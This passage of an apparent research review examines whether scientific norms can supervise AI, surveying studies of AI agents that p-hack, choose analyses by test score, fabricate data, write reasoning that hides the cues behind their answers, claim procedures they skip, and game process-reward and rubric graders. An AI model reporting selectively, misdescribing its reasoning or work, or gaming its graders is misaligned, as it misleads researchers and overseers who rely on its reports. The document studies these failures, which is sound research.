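The largest gap is for registered reports, where reviewers assess the plan before data collection and the journal guarantees to publish the accepted study. Part of that gap must come from the guarantee, because studies with null results no longer go unpublished. Researchers may also register their riskier hypotheses. The comparisons therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from limiting the choice of analysis, but it is hard to explain a literature in which 96% of papers confirm their hypothesis without some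 kind of selection.

### Checklists that nobody compares with the paper

Researchers complete reporting checklists at the end of a project. The 2010 ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist improved their papers. In this trial, known as IICARus, 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE were randomly assigned either to normal handling or to a group whose authors were asked for the checklist. Those authors had to give the page on which they had addressed each item. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

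The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group they came from. No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. The only clear improvement was in describing how the animals were kept, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group did, compared with 52.1% in the other. About 19% of papers in each group reported blinding, meaning that whoever measured the outcome did not know which animals had received the treatment.

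Authors had returned a completed checklist for 301 of the 332 papers in the checklist group, but nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The papers reported so little that many of the entries must have been wrong or have indicated that something was missing. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found inconsistencies between what authors had claimed in their checklists and what they had published, though only three of the papers it examined included a checklist.

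The timing of the checklist may explain why housing details improved and blinding did not. When a paper is submitted, an author can still look up the animals' food and lighting, but cannot blind an experiment that is already over.

Stricter checklist policies have worked better. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved at ten Nature journals, compared with similar journals, after those journals made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. They also cite earlier findings that reporting improves when peer reviewers check it against the guidelines. As with surgical checklists, a completed form alone is weak evidence of how well the work was done.

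### AI scientist systems that choose by test score

Some AI systems now carry out whole machine-learning projects, from idea to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for several kinds of bad practice. The task, which they invented and neither system could have seen in training, was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

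Machine-learning researchers usually train a method on one set of data, compare versions of it on a second (the validation set) and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end. Choosing between versions by their test scores is the same mistake as reporting the best of ten analyses. To see whether the systems made this mistake, Luo and colleagues took groups of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst on all three sets, and had each system's scoring function pick one. They then reversed only the test scores.

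| Experiment picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst experiment almost half the time once that experiment had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made much the same choices whichever experiment scored best.

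The results for other bad practices were more mixed. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy benchmarks 47.1% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each, and 18.0% when it couldn't. But Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately reported only its more flattering metric, and Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed the metrics.

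Neither system trained on the test data either. The team checked this by giving 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so that a method that had not trained on them should score no more than about 80% or 70% respectively. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three runs. It had made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied, and the final papers sometimes did not mention this.

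Someone reading only the papers would probably have missed these problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to sort projects with a known fault from projects without one. They had planted some of the faults. When the model saw only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time, although it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects.

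### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Those two systems used models that are now old, and newer agents are capable analysts. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 93.4% accuracy on tasks of reproducing results from 54 published papers. But the original researchers had already chosen the analyses.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. They asked an AI agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 usable datasets. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude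 Opus 5.5.

If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give at least one false positive in about 60% of datasets. Reaching 98% would take the equivalent of about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna presumably also searched through subgroups and regression models.

Each analysis was reasonable on its own. In a related experiment, the team took programs the agent had written and ran them on new datasets that contained no real effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test should. The fault was in how the agent chose which analysis to report.

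In the agents' defence, the request practically invited a search and included an instruction to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. Some agents went further and corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run. This correction is a recognised scientific norm, but it didn't solve the problem because the agents had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues measure this selection in a way that is impossible with people. They wipe the agent's memory and run it again on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they check whether the original analysis looks at least as significant as it did the first time, and whether the agent picks that analysis again. The selection multiplier λ compares two rates:

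λ = P(agent picks the analysis | it looks this significant) / P(agent picks the analysis)

The corrected p-value is λ times the reported one, where λ is 1 if the agent ignores the results when choosing. In the employment trials the median λ was 17 to 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.17 to 0.19.

The team also simulated trials in which the programme really did raise employment. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result:

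| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | GPT-6-Luna's own p-value | Test corrected by rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (by design) | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

The agent's own p-value was nearly useless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 100 / 98, or 1.02. Correction made a significant result informative again, but it needed 240 reruns per analysis and missed about half of the smaller effects. A test fixed in advance takes less computation and is more sensitive, provided the researcher already knows what to test.

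### Sound analyses, selected for significance

The same team also tried GPT-6-Luna on data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The team asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. It reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In the reruns, it picked this analysis 12.6% of the time when the analysis looked at least that significant and 7.2% of the time when it didn't. That gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043.

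The effect is much milder than in the employment trials, but the agent's choices still followed the results. It was at least twice as likely to use a given measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after a second model audited the verdicts. Both models' verdicts could be correct, because checking whether an analysis is defensible doesn't reveal why the agent chose it.

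Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selective reporting on the same data. It declined to lead with its strongest-looking result, writing that it had examined about 30 results and that reporting only the best would exaggerate the evidence. But the same model reported a significant result in 74% of the employment trials where there was no effect to find, so a model's good behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

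Earlier experiments steered agents more openly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents analyzed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for welfare, and their conclusions tended to match their assigned pro-immigration or anti-immigration personas. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. For GPT-6-Luna at least, an ordinary request for something compelling distorted the results more than an assigned ideology did.

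A longer list of rules might not cover all the relevant choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the team added an AI auditor after some pilot runs produced confident reports with invented results. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), conclusions still varied with model and persona among runs that passed the audit. About a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions the team recovered did not fit its list of possible choices, and in one example such a decision changed the conclusion.

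Preregistration is also easier to defeat when analyses take little effort to run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration cannot protect studies that use a language model to label or generate data, because a researcher could privately run an existing model, find a set-up that gives a significant result and then register it. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released.

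The blog dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises a working paper in which Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue more generally that norms of evidence depend on how hard evidence is to produce. A significant result meant more when a researcher could make only a few attempts. Fishman and Sekeres propose that researchers commit in advance to the whole set of analyses they will search, and that journals audit the full record instead of the single reported result.

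### Rubrics drawn from scientific papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses scientific norms as a reward. The team automatically extracted research goals from published papers, along with a rubric for judging plans to reach each goal. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write plans, with the model itself scoring the plans against the rubrics. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and they approved 84% of the rubrics.

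This is encouraging because the experts' preferences are a check independent of the reward. The team scored plans because running the experiments would have been slow and expensive. But most of the psychologists Claesen and colleagues studied had departed from their plans in some way without fully disclosing it, and training that rewards a model only for its plan gives it no incentive to follow that plan.

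A rubric drawn from papers is also limited to what the researchers chose to write down. If the iron researcher publishes one analysis and omits the other nine, a rubric based on that paper will probably require a randomised design and a suitable statistical test, but not a report of how many analyses the researcher tried. A developer could add that requirement, but the grader would need the agent's full logs to check it.

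## Reasoning traces that do not report how the answer was reached

Gunsilius and colleagues could show how an AI agent had selected its analysis because they could wipe its memory and run it again hundreds of times. A grader who scores a single reasoning trace has only the text, which may leave out what determined the answer. In experiments since 2023, models have repeatedly written sound-looking arguments for answers they reached in some other way. If the answer didn't depend on the argument, the argument's compliance with a professional norm offers little reassurance.

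### Correct, persuasive and faithful traces

A trace is correct if its statements are true and its steps follow, persuasive if a reader would accept it, and faithful if it reports the computation that produced the answer. Any two of these can come apart, as in three imaginary answers to the iron question:

| Trace | Correct | Persuasive | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises three good trials accurately, but the model chose its answer because the user had said that iron works | Yes | Yes | No |
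| Misreads a table in fluent prose, and the answer follows from the misreading | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the right answer through valid but disordered notes that most readers would distrust | Yes | No | Yes |

A grader applying a written norm would probably pass the trace that summarises three good trials. But there is reason to object even when the answer is right. If the next user says that iron is useless, the model may write an equally tidy case for the opposite answer, perhaps from three other trials.

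*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates two kinds of unfaithful trace. In post-hoc reasoning, the model justifies an answer it had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Post-hoc reasoning can appear before the answer in a trace. As *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out, this order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer, which may have been inevitable from the start. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, for example if the model writes out its actual grounds for deciding.

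### Planting a cue

Researchers usually can't observe the computation behind an answer directly, so they change something that influences it and see whether the trace mentions the change. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In its usual form, it has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer.
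3. Keep the cases where the cue changed the answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues tested models on reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, using cues including answers attributed to an authority and positional patterns in the worked examples. The cues systematically influenced the models, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

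In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. They put six types of cue, such as a user's suggestion or a visual pattern, into multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain why the models omitted the cue.

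These percentages cover only answers that a cue influenced. Most everyday questions don't come with a planted answer, so the percentages don't mean that three quarters of Claude's everyday traces are unfaithful.

Young ran the same six types of cue on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, enough to ask each model every question once without a cue and once with each type of cue. A cue influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

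The models acknowledged a user's suggestion only 53.9% of the time and cues that appealed to consistency only 35.5%, though Young had expected them to be least open about cues hidden in metadata or in information about the grading. In another experiment that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A supervisor who saw the model flag the harmful hints could easily conclude that it reports everything that influences it.

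The acknowledgement rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For users' suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too wide to dismiss as a product of the classification method.

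A keyword count found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the cue and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary that omits most of the earlier text. Either way, a grader who sees only the final answer will miss many cues that the full trace would have revealed.

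### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planted cues, which could be criticized as artificial. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the right answers must be opposite. They asked 15 leading models each question ten times.

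In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they swapped the places, the correct answer was yes, but the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Either trace might convince a reader who saw it alone, but the model applied a different standard in each.

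The team counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that group of questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short budget for extended thinking, was unfaithful on two pairs (0.04%).

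These cases might have an innocent explanation, since changing the order of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and so its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't settled whether the facts lead to the answer or the model chooses facts to fit the answer. But they could partly predict the model's leaning from its internal state before it had written any reasoning, which is more consistent with rationalisation. When they took many more samples for the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, an average of 76% of those pairs still met the criteria, so most were not flukes.

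### Whether newer models do better

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost perfectly on these reversed questions, but its reasoning left out three quarters of the planted cues that influenced it. The tests measure different things, so a good score on one does not show that a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

Newer models often do better on both tests, but not always. The least faithful models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues were mostly small or old, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was unfaithful on 1.84% of pairs, compared with 0.45% for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did slightly worse with the largest thinking budget than with the smallest, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

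DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9% is not directly comparable with the 39% that Chen and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1, because the two studies used different scoring methods. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Young tested only open-weight models, so the results may not carry over to the leading closed ones.

### Settling on an answer early

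These tests need a cue planted by the researcher or a question that can be reversed, and a supervisor reading a literature review has neither. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how committed the model is to its answer as it writes. The method, ConfLens, stops the trace after each step and examines the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If they are concentrated on a few answers, the model is largely committed. ConfLens combines these measurements into one score, which is high when the model commits early.

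The team tested ConfLens in settings where they knew models took shortcuts. In one, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value. In another, training had taught the model to use an answer hidden in the prompt, such as in the question's index number. In a third, training had rewarded any maths answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. The team labelled a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or loophole in place but failed without it.

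The table compares ConfLens with GPT-4o reading the text of the trace. The scores are F1, which combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The model tested was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Source of the shortcut | Maths: reading the text | Maths: ConfLens | Code: reading the text | Code: ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's suggestion | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.627 | 0.633 |
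| Hidden answer | 0.622 | 0.904 | 0.384 | 0.748 |
| Loophole in the reward | 0.602 | 0.906 | 0.522 | 0.796 |

ConfLens was much better than the reader at catching shortcuts the model had learned in training, but barely better on code when the prompt contained the professor's suggestion. The model also rated its own confidence at each step, but in the two settings where training had taught it a shortcut, those ratings distinguished shortcuts from honest reasoning no better than chance.

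These results come from small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on maths and code, and GPT-4o is an old model to use as the reader. Early commitment also isn't always a fault. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning when their initial beliefs were strong, and that unfaithfulness was more likely when those beliefs were weak. The maths problems used to test ConfLens were deliberately hard. On easy ones, a model may not need to work through the problem to reach the answer, just as an experienced doctor can recognise chickenpox on sight.

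Early commitment matters more when the norm requires an open mind. In a differential diagnosis, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms before choosing one. If a model has already settled on pneumonia and then lists four alternatives, it has produced the required document, but none of the alternatives could have been chosen. A grader couldn't tell this from the list, but something like ConfLens might detect it.

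### Agents that promise a procedure

It is hard to check whether a trace reports the model's inner computation, but much easier to check whether an agent did what it said it would do, because the software around the agent can log every file it opens and every tool it uses. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares agents' promises with these logs. In its motivating example, an auditor tells an agent to open each of fifty files individually, and the agent agrees but then processes them all with a single batch command.

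Shin gave six models a set of 50 files and described the task in four ways. The table shows the average share of files they opened individually, over ten sessions for each combination:

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
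| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

Shin emphasises the default column, in which no model opened any file individually, although Claude Sonnet 4 verbally agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions. But the paper gives the default wording only as "check these files". If the prompt said nothing else about method, a batch command was a sensible way to check them. The verbal agreements suggest that the prompt said more, but the paper leaves this unclear.

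The first column is easier to interpret. When explicitly told not to read in batches, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually, while Llama opened 10% and GPT-4o opened none. So some models ignored a clear instruction about method, but most largely followed it.

Other experiments suggest that the habit is fairly easy to break. A single mid-session correction fixed it in all 30 sessions where Shin tried this under the default wording. Removing the batch tool raised individual reading from 0% to 74.7%, unsurprisingly, since the easy alternative was gone.

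The study has other limits. Shin is its only author, and most of the models were already old when it appeared in May 2026. Shin claims that no earlier benchmark measured whether agents follow a prescribed process, but two months earlier Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) had presented a compliance score and a small study of automatic process evaluation in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*. They warn that judging agents only by results can hide skipped steps and tool use that never happened.

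### What a reader can learn from the text

Shin also claims to prove that nobody can detect the gap between promise and action from text alone, however good the reader. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be what the agent did, Y the text it wrote, and f(Y) a reader's verdict. Then

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A reader therefore can't learn more about the agent's behaviour than the text carries. But this doesn't show that the text carries nothing.

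Suppose half of all sessions comply, and that compliant sessions quote a telling detail from the fiftieth file 80% of the time, while the others do so 20% of the time. A reader can then get at most about 0.28 bits of information about compliance from the text, out of the 1 bit needed to be certain. A reader who judges compliance by whether the detail appears will still be right 80% of the time.

Shin gets from "no more than the text carries" to "nothing" by defining the gap as the part of behaviour that the text can't predict:

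D = B − E[B | Y]

where E[B | Y] is the best estimate of B from the text. The proof then assumes that D is statistically independent of the text. In the example, score compliance as 1 and non-compliance as 0. When the detail is present, the best estimate is 0.8, so D is either 0.2 or −0.8. When it is absent, the estimate is 0.2, so D is either 0.8 or −0.2. D depends on the text, and the assumption fails. For any yes-or-no measure of compliance, the assumption holds only if the text reveals nothing about compliance or settles it completely. The proof more or less assumes what it sets out to show.

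The experimental evidence is also weaker than it looks. Nine volunteers without relevant expertise read the text of 29 sessions and sorted them into genuine, partial and false compliance. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Guessing at random would have identified about five, so the volunteers were probably too suspicious, not just uninformed.

Six language models averaged 40% to 53% accuracy on the same sessions, and the best reached 60%. Shin compares this with 33% for random guessing, but a judge that labelled every session compliant would have been right on 15 of 29, or 52%. These results can't show that the text was informative, though a better reader, or one who knew what the files contained, might still have succeeded.

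The claim still has some merit. An agent can write "I will read each file individually" whether or not it does so. If the words are the same in both cases, reading them more carefully won't show which happened. They then have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the ticks on the Adelaide hospital's checklists, which Shin also cites. A log avoids this problem because the agent doesn't write it.

### Professional format without the substance

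Shin's other tasks resemble professional procedures. In one, the agent had to scan records for personal information and mask it before analysing them. The agent had no batch tool to use as a shortcut, yet compliance averaged 4% across the six models, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 12%. In another task, the agent had to record a rationale for each decision, as auditors do, and compliance averaged 97%.

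The models nearly always wrote the justification and skipped the protective step. Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed, helpful text but not the order in which an agent acts. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the reward, so they can't confirm it.

The 97% also needs careful interpretation, because the log showed only whether a rationale accompanied each decision, and nobody tested whether that rationale was the real reason. The planted-cue experiments suggest that it often might not be, at least when something in the prompt has pushed the model towards an answer. A regulator inspecting these audit trails would find them almost complete but could learn little about how the agent made its decisions.

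Models can also imitate the even stricter professional format of mathematical proof. When Arcuschin and colleagues gave models hard maths problems, some reached the right answer by a clearly illogical step and presented the whole as a rigorous proof, without disclosing the jump in the trace. The same model classified the step as illogical when shown it in a separate session, so it had written the proof despite being able to recognise the fault.

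Medicine has similar cases. Shin cites stress tests by Gu and colleagues (2025), which found health AI models that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons and performed worse when the prompt changed. Such answers are a poor guide to how the model will perform on the next patient's case.

### Where the written steps do necessary work

Writing out the steps does help models on many problems, so reasoning traces are not just for show. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on why. One finding is that reasoning models do about as much computation for each piece of text as the models they were built from, and improve because they have more text to work with. If a model needs to write out intermediate results to solve a problem, it can't easily do the reasoning behind its answer outside the trace.

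Answers seem to depend more on the trace as problems get harder. Šekrst (2026), in the philosophy paper *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarises experiments by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues in which answers often didn't depend on the content of the trace. The written steps had more influence on problems that required more computation, and in models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Large models without that tuning tended to reach answers without relying on their traces. The planted-cue and reversed-question tests used mostly short questions, so their results may exaggerate how often answers don't depend on the trace in long, difficult tasks.

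Steps within one trace also differ in how much they affect the answer. Tutek and colleagues, whom Šekrst also describes, removed the information in individual steps from a model's parameters and checked whether its answer changed. They found that some steps were necessary and others decorative. In the work that Hu and colleagues survey, sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty were the most influential. Sentences that reflected on earlier work mostly confirmed what the model had already concluded and rarely changed the answer.

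That complicates norm-based supervision, because professional norms include many instructions to review and double-check. A rubric item such as "reconsiders the conclusion in light of the evidence" would reward sentences that usually make no difference to the answer. Reflection does have some value, since including it in training data improved models' first attempts at an answer. But a reflective paragraph is weak evidence that the model would have changed its answer if the evidence had supported a different one.

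As Young recounts, Baker and colleagues argue that a trace may be informative enough to reveal misbehaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation. This property, called monitorability, is weaker than faithfulness and depends on what the reader is looking for. An agent that has to plan a complicated way to cheat may well need to write the plan down, where a monitor can find it. A slight preference for the answer the user hinted at needs no planning, so it can shape a literature review without appearing in the trace.

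## Graders that credit the appearance of sound reasoning

Even when a trace accurately reports how a model reached its answer, a grader has to decide whether the reasoning is sound. During training, this grader is nearly always another model. In recent experiments, such graders judged ordinary text fairly well but did much worse on text from a model trained to get high scores from them.

### Combining step scores

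A process reward model scores each step, usually from 0 to 1, and the developer has to combine these scores into one reward for the whole trace. Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7:

| Rule | Reward | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.70 | Finish convincingly |
| Lowest step | 0.30 | Avoid any step that looks wrong |
| Average | 0.675 | Add steps that score above the average |
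| Product | 0.15 | Write fewer steps |

Lightman and colleagues used the product. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of the other rules, each suited to the scorers they tested. The Skywork scorers estimate the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, so the team used the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is designed to find the first error, so they used the lowest score.

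Averaging has a weakness that follows from arithmetic. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show that adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes its average by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old ones)

Adding four restatements, each scoring 0.9, to the four-step solution raises its reward by 4/8 × (0.9 − 0.675), or about 0.11, without changing the mathematics.

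The team tested such changes on 4,687 maths solutions and five process reward models. Adding redundant steps that restated or rechecked earlier work raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering steps without breaking the logic raised Math-Shepherd's score by more than 10% in 32.8% of solutions. Inserting words such as "clearly" had less effect. The redundant steps are the most worrying for a developer who applies a professional norm, because such norms often call for restating and double-checking.

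Shihab and colleagues also tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. The most balanced one used the lower of two scores, one from the process reward model and one from a general-purpose model acting as a critic. It scored 0.72 at separating altered solutions from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Penalising length helped against redundant steps but not against reordering, which leaves the length unchanged.

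### Edits that should and should not change a score

A sound scorer should ignore changes of style and react to changes of logic. Tiwari and colleagues made eight kinds of edit to existing solutions and recorded the average change in score from two models with 7 billion parameters each:

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
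| Add words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cut words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the style tests but did less well on the logic tests. In one example of a swapped question, the solution works out how far a man walks to his job, but the question asks for the length of a rope. On average, swapping the question lowered a solution's score by only 0.32 with one model and 0.20 with the other. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM lowered scores even less when there was no question.

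The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably penalising swapped questions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as largely missing them, but its averages show a slight difference in the opposite direction. Both models barely penalised some serious faults.

The style results also don't necessarily conflict with the 47.6% that Shihab and colleagues report for the same Qwen model. Adding words within a step is different from adding whole steps, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score, which an extra step can't directly raise.

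### Training against a process reward model

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against the scorer. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, and problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. The scorer's output was the only reward. The paper's headline result is a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines two runs:

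| Scorer | Reward | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

The second output is a natural result of taking the lowest step score. Its only step gets full marks because it makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong. In the Skywork run, the scorer estimated the chance of success, and the model learned to look as if it was making progress.

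The team measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style by testing the model on new problems, from AIME 2025, and rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641, but rephrasing brought the latter down to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

of the gain. The other 57% was not necessarily better reasoning. It survived rephrasing, but the model still got nearly all its training problems wrong, so much of it was probably content that looked right to the scorer.

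Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02. The comparison is imperfect because that test used the larger Skywork scorer, but it suggests that a scorer that is barely affected by style in ordinary text can still give higher scores to a style that emerges later in training. The team could also use a scorer's internals to search for strings that raised the scores of wrong solutions, although this worked far better on the smallest scorer than on the two larger ones.

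The trained model was very small and could hardly ever have solved such hard problems, so gaming the scorer was almost the only way it could increase its reward. A stronger model could get more of its reward by solving the problems. These runs are therefore better evidence that the scorers are exploitable than of how often exploitation would happen in a large developer's training.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

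Outside mathematics, developers more often grade with a rubric. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

Here w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults and give a response credit for avoiding them.

Suppose a tired adult asks about taking iron, and the rubric has three criteria:

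- Advises a blood test before starting iron and warns that too much iron is harmful (weight 5).
- Names two foods rich in iron (weight 3).
- Suggests seeing a doctor if the tiredness lasts (weight 2).

The model recommends a blood test, names lentils and spinach, and suggests seeing a doctor, but gives no warning. The first criterion requires both the blood test and the warning, so a strict grader gives it no credit and the reward is (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. A lenient grader credits the whole criterion for the blood test alone, so the reward is 1. Adding the warning would double the strict grader's reward but leave the lenient grader's unchanged, so training against the lenient grader would not teach the model to include it.

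### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often training exploits such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose verdicts did not affect the reward, then graded the responses with the same rubrics.

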